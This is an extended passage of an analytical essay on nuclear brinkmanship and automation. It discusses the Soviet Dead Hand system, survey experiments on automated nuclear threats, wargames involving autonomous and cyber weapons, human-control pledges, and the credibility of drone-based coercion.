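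Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes the system as more automated, drawing on interviews with people who had designed and operated it. His main evidence is an exercise on 13 November 1984, in which American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired forty minutes apart. The general staff first sent a "fail deadly" message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the code needed to unlock the missiles and allowed the station to act alone. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

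In a real war, the station's equipment would have sent the order after detecting nearby nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the general staff. Blair says that a small team at the station still had to carry out some mechanical procedures, but that the rest was automatic and could bypass the missile crews.

The accounts differ over how much the people in the bunker could decide. An officer given authority to launch could presumably decline to do so, whereas the team Blair describes seems to have been there to work the equipment. In every version, though, people had to activate the system beforehand and take some final action, which is why most writers call it semi-automatic.

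Perimeter would have been a poor tool of coercion, partly because it was secret. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, say that after Washington learned of the system, it signalled in its nuclear doctrine that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If so, Perimeter influenced American behaviour only after it was no longer secret.

The Soviet Dead Hand was built for retaliation, the one nuclear threat that is fairly easy to believe. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) suggests that it let Soviet leaders wait out a first strike, confident that a response would follow even if they died. A machine meant to win an island would have to react to something much smaller than a nuclear explosion, such as a ship docking or aircraft taking off. Such events happen every day for innocent reasons and would be harder to interpret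 from sensor data.

The United States relied more on people. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an automated threat would help a state take something. No state has tried this openly, so they ran three survey experiments in Britain, registering their hypotheses in advance.

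In the scenario, it is 2030 and the war in Ukraine ended five years ago. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. (Another version, with a vaguer nuclear threat, proved less credible and less effective than both of these.)

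Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support Britain in crossing it, which measured the threat's effectiveness. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

| Study | Respondents | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of a mistaken launch |
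|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | 800 UK citizens | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 UK citizens | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 3, October 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament | No significant difference, about 39% for both | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In Study 1, respondents in the automated group read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that this wording exaggerated the contrast, since a real system might well include an override, so they removed it from Study 2 along with the matching sentence about Putin. In Study 2, the automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on backing down, though in the expected direction, was no longer statistically significant.

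Because Study 3 sampled so few MPs, each one saw both versions of the threat, in random order. This makes a difference between the versions easier to detect, but it also makes it easier for respondents to guess what the researchers are looking for. Schwartz and Horowitz cite earlier research to defend the method.

They had also expected automation to work against Russia by making the British public feel more threatened, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. Study 1 found no significant change in any of these. A Russian invasion accompanied by any nuclear threat had probably already alarmed people so much that automating the threat made little difference.

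Automating a threat does not guarantee success in a crisis. In Study 1, between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported crossing the red line. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" and automation "far from a panacea for coercion".

### Why the MPs backed down

According to the theory, automating a threat makes the target more likely to back down because the threat becomes more believable. But in Study 2, automation made the threat more believable to respondents and did not make them significantly more willing to back down. The MPs in Study 3 did become more willing to back down, although they did not find the threat more believable.

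Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' responses, one of which is uncertainty. An MP might give 39% as the best guess for both threats but feel much less sure of that figure when a computer is in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with it. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it's sensible to believe in God, even if he probably doesn't exist, because the penalty for being wrong might be infinite.

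In a simple calculation of resolve, however, an uncertain estimate of 39% has the same effect as a confident one. Someone determined above all to avoid the worst outcome should back down from a 39% chance of nuclear attack regardless of who or what controls the missiles. The explanation therefore needs another assumption, such as that people dislike unknown odds, as many do.

Their other explanation is that MPs may have found it easier to justify retreat to the public by pointing to an unprecedented machine than to an ordinary threat from Putin. This fits the numbers better. In Powell's formula for resolve, a less humiliating retreat means a smaller loss from submitting, which lowers the risk a state will accept even if the threat is no more credible. The study did not test either explanation separately, so both remain guesses.

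The 39% is also a problem for the theory. Automation is supposed to make nuclear threats credible when nobody believes a leader would choose nuclear war, but these MPs already thought there was a substantial chance that Putin would. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that the lack of any gain in credibility suggests the incentives to automate are somewhat limited.

The public's fear of accidents is harder to interpret. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest it could help the coercer, because a frightened target has more reason to give in. But the survey question was about a mistaken launch even if NATO didn't cross the red line. In Study 1, the perceived risk of crossing the line rose by 12.3 points, and that of not crossing it by more than 13. If respondents meant both answers literally, automation made the world look more dangerous without making obedience look any safer. They may instead have assumed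 that Russia would switch the system off once the crisis ended, in which case giving in quickly would make sense. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The scenario also tests what is in form deterrence, the easier kind of coercion, because Putin demands that NATO refrain from attacking. Schwartz and Horowitz note that one could also call this compellence, since NATO would have to abandon an existing promise to Estonia. An automated threat meant to force NATO troops out of a country by a deadline might be less effective.

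### Proving that the machine is on

Respondents who read about the automated threat read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was on. Those who read about the human-controlled threat also read confirmation of his order, so the comparison is fair. But in both cases the target knows the threat is real, which would be very hard to establish for an automated threat.

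The other driver can see a steering wheel lying on the road, but software gives no such visible sign. A missile looks the same whether a computer or an officer controls its launch, and a programmer could add an override overnight without changing anything a satellite can photograph. A successful test would show that the system can launch a missile by itself, but not that anyone has left it on or that no one can stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system is on could weaken the threat, and cite Horowitz's earlier article *When Speed Kills* (2019) on this point.

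Publishing the code would help only a little. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share it, since an enemy might find a weakness. Even if a state did, outsiders could not easily check that the published program was the one in use.

States also have a reason to lie. If claiming to have automated its missiles is enough to win concessions, a government can make the claim and keep control of them. In the island crisis, switching on a real machine that is certain to fire on disobedience is worthwhile only if the chance of disobedience is below the challenger's limit of about 2%. An equally convincing bluff would bring the same gains and would not cause a nuclear war if it failed. The defender can do this calculation too, and should conclude that the machine is probably fake.

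Leaders' habits support the same conclusion. Horowitz argues that they generally avoid limiting their own choices about escalation, and that militaries like to have full control of their weapons, especially the most destructive ones.

Schwartz and Horowitz give several reasons why a rival might believe that a state has automated a launch. Recent advances in AI make it technically believable. A government that is losing a war may look desperate enough to try it, as may an autocrat who doesn't trust his own army. A leader who publicly announces such a system stakes his reputation on it, and spies or intercepted messages might support the claim.

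Their best answer is that the target doesn't have to be sure. Suppose the defender thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the machine is on and, if it is, a one-in-four chance that nobody would stop it in time. That gives a 5% risk of nuclear war, five times the defender's limit of about 1%. Doubt weakens an automated threat, but the threat can still work if the doubt isn't overwhelming and the defender can remove the risk by leaving.

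### When both sides commit

Throwing out the steering wheel to win a game of chicken has a well-known flaw, which is that both drivers can do it. Schwartz and Horowitz use the game to explain automated threats but don't analyse this case.

The danger depends on what triggers each machine. Two systems like Perimeter could coexist for decades, because each would fire only after a nuclear attack, and neither side would have to attack. The danger would come from a false alarm. A different danger arises when the two commitments are incompatible. Suppose the challenger's software will launch missiles if another supply ship docks at the island, and the defender responds with uncrewed supply ships that sail on a fixed schedule and can't be recalled. Both sides have committed themselves exactly as the theory recommends, and the next scheduled delivery will start a nuclear war.

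A rational government wouldn't send those ships if it believed the machine would carry out the threat. If one side commits first and the other sees it in time, the second side should give way, so each has a reason to hurry. But switching on software might take minutes, whereas convincing a foreign government that it's on and can't be stopped would probably take much longer. Both sides could commit during that gap, each thinking it was first.

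The payoffs for the game of chicken in the introduction give a rough idea of how often two well-informed governments would collide. Suppose each must choose without seeing the other's choice. In one equilibrium, where neither can do better by committing more or less often, each commits 1 time in 100, and both commit 1 time in 10,000. That low rate is reassuring only if each side knows what the dispute is worth to the other. A government convinced that its opponent will always back down, or is always bluffing, will commit every time.

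### Proposals for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin proposed an automated American system in August 2019 because they worried that warning times were shrinking. Their article, *America Needs a Dead Hand*, notes that a land-based Soviet missile took about thirty minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched one about fifteen, whereas a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. An American president might be unable to understand the attack, choose a response and transmit the order before the communications network failed.

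They considered three other remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, leaving them as little warning as Americans had, in the hope that the shared danger would pressure them into concessions on arms control.

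The AI system that Lowther and McGiffin preferred would detect an attack, select a response from options the president had approved in advance, and order it. They stressed that this went well beyond Perimeter, because the system would assess incoming weapons itself. Field pointed out that it wouldn't necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion.

Under their more detailed 2024 version, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only speed up warning and remind the president of those choices. In automatic mode, it would match an attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response. Several algorithms of different designs would make each assessment, and a human would step in if they disagreed. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, which answers Strangelove's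 objection about secrecy.

Most of the replies were critical. Horowitz told Field that a country with a secure second-strike capability can absorb some loss of warning time, because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike means a country has already suffered a first one. Horowitz also pointed out that an algorithm would have to be trained entirely on simulated data, because there have been no nuclear missile exchanges. He recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer's warning of an American attack. In an automated system, an officer in Petrov's position might trust the computer, or there might be no officer to check the warning.

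A response published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, said the diagnosis might be correct but rejected the proposed solution, and noted that even the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was sceptical. Lowther (2019) conceded in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that he and McGiffin had perhaps been naive not to expect the reaction, and said they had chosen a provocative title to attract readers.

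The proposal's main weakness as a tool of coercion is that it automates a threat most people already believe. An adversary considering a nuclear attack on American cities has little reason to think a surviving president would be too timid to respond. The system might reassure Americans that a response was still possible after their leaders were dead, but it would do much less for American credibility in smaller disputes.

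### Pledges of human control

Several governments have said they won't build such systems. In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised, in a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States made a similar promise to keep a "human in the loop" in its Nuclear Posture Review that year. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

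These promises are not binding. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the 2022 working paper doesn't mention AI. He adds that the original draft of a broader American declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear use, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed that declaration, according to Horowitz.

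Schwartz and Horowitz report that Russia has made no pledge of this kind. They list the United States, China, Britain and France as nuclear powers that have made some public commitment. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not on that list.

Little had changed by late 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a computer that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome. In September, American and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards for military AI that build on the Biden–Xi principle, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

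Nobody has settled what human control means, either. Daryl Kimball, writing in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), complains that the principle has no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account. Without an agreed definition, a Soviet government could have claimed that Perimeter kept a human in the loop because there were people in the bunker, even if Blair is right that their job was mostly to operate the equipment. The 2022 wording is stricter because it also covers the information on which leaders act, but it doesn't specify how much a person must understand or how long they must have to think.

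Schwartz and Horowitz would like a legally binding ban on automated launch, which each member would also write into its domestic law. They admit that compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify, but think cheating would have greater consequences after a formal promise. The same difficulty of inspecting software that would let a state pretend to have a machine it never built would also let a signatory secretly keep one. To threaten anyone with the machine, though, the signatory would have to reveal it and its own violation.

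## Fast, opaque and entangled systems as a source of pressure

A coercer can create a risk that it doesn't fully control without automating nuclear launch. Armed forces already use software that reacts faster than people can, AI models whose behaviour even their engineers can't always predict, and satellites and networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Any of these could turn a small clash into a large war. But governments bought them for ordinary military reasons, and most of the danger they create puts no pressure on anyone, because nobody has attached a demand to it and no concession would end it.

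### How wars widen by mistake

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, studied how a conventional war could turn nuclear when neither side wanted it to. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) applies Posen's three main causes to AI.

One cause is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. For example, if the defender bought better underwater sensors to guard its supply route, the challenger might notice that the same sensors could find its nuclear submarines. Another cause is the "fog of war", the confusion during a fight. A commander who loses contact with a ship may not know whether the enemy sank it, jammed its radio or did nothing. The last cause Posen identifies is offensive doctrine. Armed forces like to destroy an enemy's radars, headquarters and missiles early in a war, and the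 enemy may need some of these to control its nuclear weapons.

Johnson expects AI to make these problems worse. Forces that depend on large amounts of data are vulnerable without it, so each side has a reason to attack the other's data first. Faster fighting also leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. Johnson thinks AI could add new rungs and shortcuts to Kahn's ladder, which would make it easier for two governments to disagree about which rung they are on.

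A state that crosses a line without realising it can't be doing so to win a concession, so Posen's causes help a coercer only if the coercer knows that the target fears them.

### Machines that react to each other

Suppose the defender fits its supply ships with guns that fire automatically at anything approaching at high speed. The challenger's boats already return fire automatically. One boat swerves around floating wreckage towards a ship, and the ship's gun fires. The five nearest boats fire back, and the guns on the other ships respond to them. The battle could be over within a minute, with both systems working as their designers intended.

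CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* refers to fears of "flash wars" of this kind. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging and then back up in about half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but no authority can halt or reverse a battle between two states.

The challenger could use this danger by announcing that the boats will return fire automatically and then keeping them close to the ships. The threat would have to work before the shooting started, because no government can decide within forty seconds to abandon an island. Leaders would still have to decide what to do after the battle, as Pauly and McDermott's argument implies, unless they had automated that decision too.

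RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, describes a wargame about whether conflicts can escalate at machine speed. In the scenario, China had become the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had autonomous systems. Fukuda (2020), writing for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, retells the game move by move.

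The United States began the game by using a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision aid. This had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the aid. American and Japanese warships then held exercises with their missile defences on fully autonomous settings, and China only watched. China next followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. After China also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines, the United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets. The fleets suffered casualties and withdrew out of range, and China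 declared victory.

In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the machines escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage. RAND's findings from the game include inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems. In Fukuda's account, however, misunderstanding matters more than speed. The allies misread the blockade, and China may have thought that destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft was low-risk. After China's behaviour had become unacceptable to the allies, they decided to sink the submarine.

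The allies did retreat in the game, but after a missile attack had damaged their fleets. They seem to have been responding to force and the prospect of more, rather than to the fear that machines might escape human control. Fukuda draws a lesson about initiative. The United States and Japan left decisions mostly to humans and put mostly machines in harm's way, which RAND considers the safer combination. China did the reverse and was able to decide when the conflict escalated. If that happened in real crises, the more dangerous way of organising a force would also give an advantage to the side that used it. But this was one game with one group of players, and the American side said it would have considered striking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

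The effect of speed is harder to isolate in a real war. The United States used AI in the 2026 war on Iran, for example. To show that the pace of the attack won a concession, a researcher would need to identify a concession and separate the effect of the pace from the effect of the damage. That would be difficult because a faster campaign also does more damage in its first few days.

The war is also a poor test of brinkmanship. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers weren't pressuring it with the risk of a nuclear exchange that might destroy both sides.

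### Systems that nobody can predict

Errors involving AI may have led to civilian deaths in Gaza and Iran, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, which warns that similar errors could have global consequences in a conflict between the United States and China. In such a conflict, a government that had been hit might have minutes to decide whether the strike was a software error, a human mistake or a deliberate attack.

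Opacity may help a coercer make a credible threat. The threats Schelling described need an element of chance, and a challenger that can't predict what its own boats will do can honestly say so. The defender can't dismiss this as a bluff the way it could dismiss a threat to start a war deliberately.

But the defender can't predict the boats either, so it has to guess how much danger it is in. It might assume that the challenger's engineers were careful and decide to stay. Opacity also makes compliance harder. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially those meant to calm a situation. A supply captain might stop his engines to show he was giving way, and the boats' software might classify the stationary ship as preparing to launch something. Putting a human in charge of the final decision would help less than it appears to if,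 as Fukuda points out, the machine can't explain its recommendation.

Uncertainty about a human leader has given Russia some leverage, even though the United States did not give in. Soon after invading Ukraine in 2022, Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime". Trinkunas and Lin, drawing on Stein's work, say that his manipulation of uncertainty led the Biden administration to signal more clearly which advanced weapons it would not supply. The leverage was limited, though, because the United States continued to support Ukraine and kept experimenting to find out what Russia would tolerate. Ukraine also built its own cruise missiles and heavy drones to replace what it couldn't get.

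Unlike a machine, Putin could say what he objected to, respond to each new delivery of weapons and choose to do nothing. This difference matters for coercion because the Americans could learn something from his behaviour. An unpredictable machine's past behaviour is a less reliable guide, since it might not fire during nine close approaches and then fire at the tenth because of the angle of the sun.

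### Attacks that look like the start of a nuclear war

Entanglement creates danger even when all software works and humans give every order. *Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines what might happen if a state used conventional or cyber weapons against satellites, radars or communication networks that its enemy used for both nuclear and conventional operations. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect nuclear missiles but can also help defend against conventional ones, so an enemy might attack them to help its conventional missiles get through.

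Acton describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear escalation. The first is crisis instability, the familiar fear that a state will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them first. The second is "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim wrongly thinks an attack meant for the conventional war is preparation for a nuclear one. The third is the "damage-limitation window". A state may hope to reduce the harm from a nuclear attack by destroying some enemy missiles or shooting them down. If it is losing the sensors and networks it would need to do this, it may feel pressure to act while it still can.

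Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these strikes "incidental attacks" because the attacker is trying to win the conventional war and damages nuclear command as a side effect. He thinks they are becoming more likely. Conventional and cyber weapons can threaten more nuclear command systems than before, and the United States relies increasingly on equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional operations, with fewer backups since it cut costs after the Cold War. New weapons can also create new reasons to attack. If the United States deploys long-range gliding missiles with conventional warheads, Russia will probably need its early-warning satellites to detect them. The United States would then have a reason to destroy those satellites, even though they may have played no part in conventional war before.

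Missile bases have the same problem. Acton notes that some Chinese bases oversee both nuclear and conventional missile brigades, which may share communications. He says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that if the United States accidentally destroyed Chinese nuclear weapons, China would see this as extremely escalatory. Talmadge (2017) argues in *Would China Go Nuclear?* that Chinese leaders in that position might consider limited nuclear use their least bad option, despite China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. David Logan, writing for The China Story, finds that the danger is real but less acute than other analysts have feared, and that American and Chinese strategists seem to have starkly different views of it.

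A state could try to use entanglement to deter attacks. In 2018, the United States suggested that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command system. Acton considers this threat disproportionate and thinks adversaries may dismiss it as bluster.

Using entanglement to compel is odder, because the victim of the attack is the one who might start the nuclear war. The challenger would be threatening to attack the defender's satellites unless it left the island, with the risk that the defender would misunderstand the attack. For the threat to work, the challenger would have to explain the possible misunderstanding to the defender, and explaining it would make it less likely. Acton recommends raising awareness among military officials to make such misunderstandings less likely. Explanation would do less to reduce the risk from the damage-limitation window,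 since a blinded state has lost its sensors whatever the attacker meant.

Many leaders may not see the danger, and a leader who has never considered it won't give anything up to avoid it. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov say in *Entanglement* that politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger because they assume escalation would be deliberate.

### China's search for leverage

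China is the main example of a state that may have set out to use these risks. In *Strategic Substitution*, Cunningham (2022) argues that after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China turned to "information-age weapons" to gain coercive leverage over the United States: offensive cyber operations, anti-satellite weapons and accurate conventional missiles. Her book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) develops the theory.

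In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, Cunningham calls China's problem the limited war dilemma, in which a nuclear-armed state wants to use its forces to coerce a rival without causing a nuclear catastrophe. Such a state could threaten to use nuclear weapons first or build conventional forces strong enough to win outright, but China rejected both options after Belgrade. Zhu Guangya, a nuclear scientist who advised the military, doubted that threats of first use would work against another nuclear power. China also lacked the money and equipment to catch up with American conventional forces quickly. President Jiang Zemin wanted leverage urgently but had no strong views about which weapons should provide it, so he left the military to study the options and recommend some.

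Information-age weapons took less time to build than a modern air force, and threats to use them were more credible than threats of a nuclear first strike. Cunningham lists three features that make a weapon suitable for coercion. It must threaten large-scale damage that is hard to defend against, its use must cross an important threshold in a limited war, and it must share technology with nuclear arsenals, so that using it could lead to inadvertent nuclear escalation. AI doesn't qualify because it is a general-purpose technology, although it might improve the weapons that do.

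In strategic substitution, that last feature makes entanglement useful to the coercer. China would attack American satellites or networks and dare the United States to use nuclear weapons first. As in conventional options theory, the United States would have to take the most dangerous step, but China would not need to win a local battle first.

One objection is that Chinese leaders may not have intended to exploit the risk of nuclear escalation. Sundquist (2024) says that China's nuclear strategists have long assumed that nuclear and conventional conflict can stay separate, and that the nuclear arsenal exists only to guarantee retaliation. Sundquist contrasts this with Schelling's brinkmanship. If Chinese leaders believed that a cyberattack was unlikely to lead to nuclear war, they may have valued it mainly for the damage it would do. The purchases can't show which motive they had, because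 they would look the same in either case.

Kania (2025), in *The Logic of Strategic Substitution*, admires Cunningham's research but doubts that the weapons can send clear messages. She discusses Volt Typhoon, in which Chinese hackers reportedly placed malicious software in important American systems. Chinese officials later seem to have acknowledged the operation to surprised American counterparts and linked it to American support for Taiwan. Public reports don't make clear whether China meant to punish, coerce or deter. In a crisis, the United States might also mistake an intrusion meant as a warning for the start of an attack, because the technical signs are much the same.

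Cunningham acknowledges several weaknesses. By about 2010, Chinese leaders had realised that their own country was vulnerable to cyberattacks, and they imposed stricter control over the military's hackers. China has studied Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine, which had disappointing results. The United States is replacing a few very expensive satellites with large numbers of cheaper ones, so destroying some will matter less. Most importantly, nobody has tested strategic substitution in a serious crisis. In a talk at UCLA, Cunningham called it a gamble on an "unproven approach". The theory explains why China bought certain weapons, but it is much weaker evidence that those weapons would make the United States back down.

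### What players did with a cyber weapon

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tests more directly how people behave when they can attack nuclear command. It reports on a wargame run between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Argentina, Norway and Stanford University. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience.

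Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed state whose equally powerful neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told some teams that the neighbour could do the same to them. The table shows the results.

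| What the team had | Teams in each scenario | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first | Used the cyber weapon in the second | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 27, then 24 | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 30, then 26 | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 30, then 23 | 28% | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28, then 24 | 28% | None provided | 0% |

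In this game, the teams with the cyber weapon were more dangerous, although much earlier writing predicted that a state would be most dangerous when it feared losing control of its nuclear weapons. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with the cyber weapon did so in the second. The weapon also encouraged wider attacks. In the second scenario, forty-three teams wrote about trying to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and nineteen of those planned to combine the cyberattack with other methods, such as air strikes.

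Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. The instructions described the weapon and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability. More than 30% of the teams without the weapon invented one in the second scenario and included it in their plans.

A few teams tried outright coercion. One planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear command network, reveal the attack, and give the neighbour three hours to leave or face a nuclear attack. The game can't show whether this would have worked, because each team wrote one plan per scenario, with no opponent to respond, and the researchers didn't play out the results.

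Most players who used the weapon gave a different reason: they wanted to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought it less escalatory than the alternatives. They therefore thought they were making themselves safer rather than running a shared risk to frighten the other side, but the plans they chose could convince the neighbour it was about to lose its nuclear forces.

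The vulnerability gave a coercer more leverage. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% said it made them more restrained about nuclear use in the first scenario, and 48% said so in the second. One wrote that they doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real". But some vulnerable teams responded by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to an automated system, and one intended to tell the neighbour about it.

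The large sample makes this much stronger evidence than a single wargame, but only eight or nine teams used nuclear weapons, and the gap in alert rates in the first scenario amounts to three or four teams in each group. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful, so that if it had no effect, they could rule out an effect from weaker ones too. A real attack on a well-designed command network would be less likely to disable all of it at once, and real leaders might trust such a weapon less.

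### Can a state choose how much risk to create?

To use brinkmanship, a state must be able to raise the risk by roughly the amount it wants and then lower it. In the island crisis, the defender will accept a total risk of about 1% and the challenger about 2%. If the challenger expects its boats to add 0.1% a day, it might plan to stay for fifteen days, for a total of about 1.5%.

If the true daily risk is a third of the challenger's estimate, the total is only 0.5%, and a well-informed defender will stay. If the daily risk is three times the estimate, the total is about 4.4%, more than twice the risk the challenger would accept for the island. The challenger does worst when the risk is high but the defender believes it is low, because the challenger then faces the danger without gaining any leverage.

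A challenger that cared much more about the island would not need to be as precise. If it valued the island at 100 instead of 20, its limit would be about 9%. It could aim for 3%, be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and still end up between the two limits. But by Powell's argument, a defender that knew the challenger cared this much would leave before the boats arrived. The crises that do happen are more likely to involve a small or uncertain gap between the limits, where precision matters most.

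There are some reasons to think states can control risk well enough. A challenger can start with five boats instead of sixty, keep them further away, or require human approval before they fire. Players in RAND's game changed their systems' autonomous settings to signal resolve. Trinkunas and Lin observe that cyberattacks, hypersonic missiles and precision strikes have not yet led to nuclear use in Ukraine, where Western governments increased aid in steps and watched Russia's reaction. Schneider and colleagues cite a growing number of case studies, experiments and wargames that found little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent.

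This record shows that states can use these technologies without automatically causing a disaster, but not that they know how large the risk is. A state that runs a 2% risk of nuclear war will usually avoid one, and its leaders may conclude that the risk was zero. Western governments also had weeks or months to study Russia's reaction to each step, which they wouldn't have in a battle between automated systems. Kania is concerned by Chinese leaders' apparent confidence that they can control escalation, and the cyber wargame suggests that people easily become this confident.

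A frightened target might also delegate launch authority to its commanders, or prepare to fire as soon as it detects an attack. Acton thinks China might temporarily do the latter in a crisis, which would make an attack on its early-warning systems more dangerous. The challenger would then have helped create a risk that the target controlled. If the challenger sent its boats home, that wouldn't immediately persuade the target to take its missiles off alert.

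Some risks are also much easier to withdraw than others. The defender can watch boats leave, but it can't see whether the challenger has changed the software in those that remain nearby, and it would struggle to prove that hackers had left its networks. The challenger can't restore a satellite it has destroyed. Suppose it destroys an early-warning satellite, which creates a 2% risk of nuclear war, and the risk would still be 1.5% if the garrison left. Leaving would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point. The defender values the island more than that reduction, so the garrison should stay.

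Threatening to destroy the satellite would make more sense than destroying it, because the defender could still avoid all of the risk by complying. The challenger would need the defender to believe that it was willing to attack and accept the 2% risk, which is the most it would run for the island. If the defender refused, the challenger would have to either back down or create a danger it couldn't undo.

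## Pressure with drones and other uncrewed systems

Drones seem well suited to applying pressure in small amounts. A state can recall them, whereas it can't undo the destruction of a satellite, and it loses only machines if the target shoots some down first. But using drones may also weaken the threat, because a government that risks only machines may not care much about what it is demanding.

### Are cheap threats credible?

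This doubt comes from the theory of costly signals. Any state that wants a concession has a reason to exaggerate its resolve, so its statements are weak evidence of that resolve. An action is stronger evidence if a less determined state would be unwilling to take it.

Suppose the challenger in the island crisis is either serious, and values the island at 20, or half-hearted, and values it at 2. The defender thinks each is equally likely. A challenger that sends crewed warships can expect to lose 5, mostly from deaths. A half-hearted challenger wouldn't accept that loss even if it were sure to win, so a defender that sees warships knows the challenger is serious. With the sixty uncrewed boats, the expected loss is only 0.5, so either kind of challenger might send them, and the defender learns nothing about the challenger's resolve from seeing them.

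Some military officers share this view. Erik Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist, ran a wargame in which players could send a B-2 bomber or an uncrewed equivalent. According to C4ISRNET's *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more*, players sometimes chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", although many teams asked to send both.

The Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart thinks signaling theory gives cost too much importance. Zegart (2014) suggested that cheap signals might become more effective than sending troops. *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2018) develops the argument and lists three advantages of drones that earlier theorists hadn't foreseen: a state can keep using them through a long conflict, the near certainty of precise punishment can change an adversary's psychology, and drones alter the relative costs of war. Zegart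 also surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than scholars had assumed.

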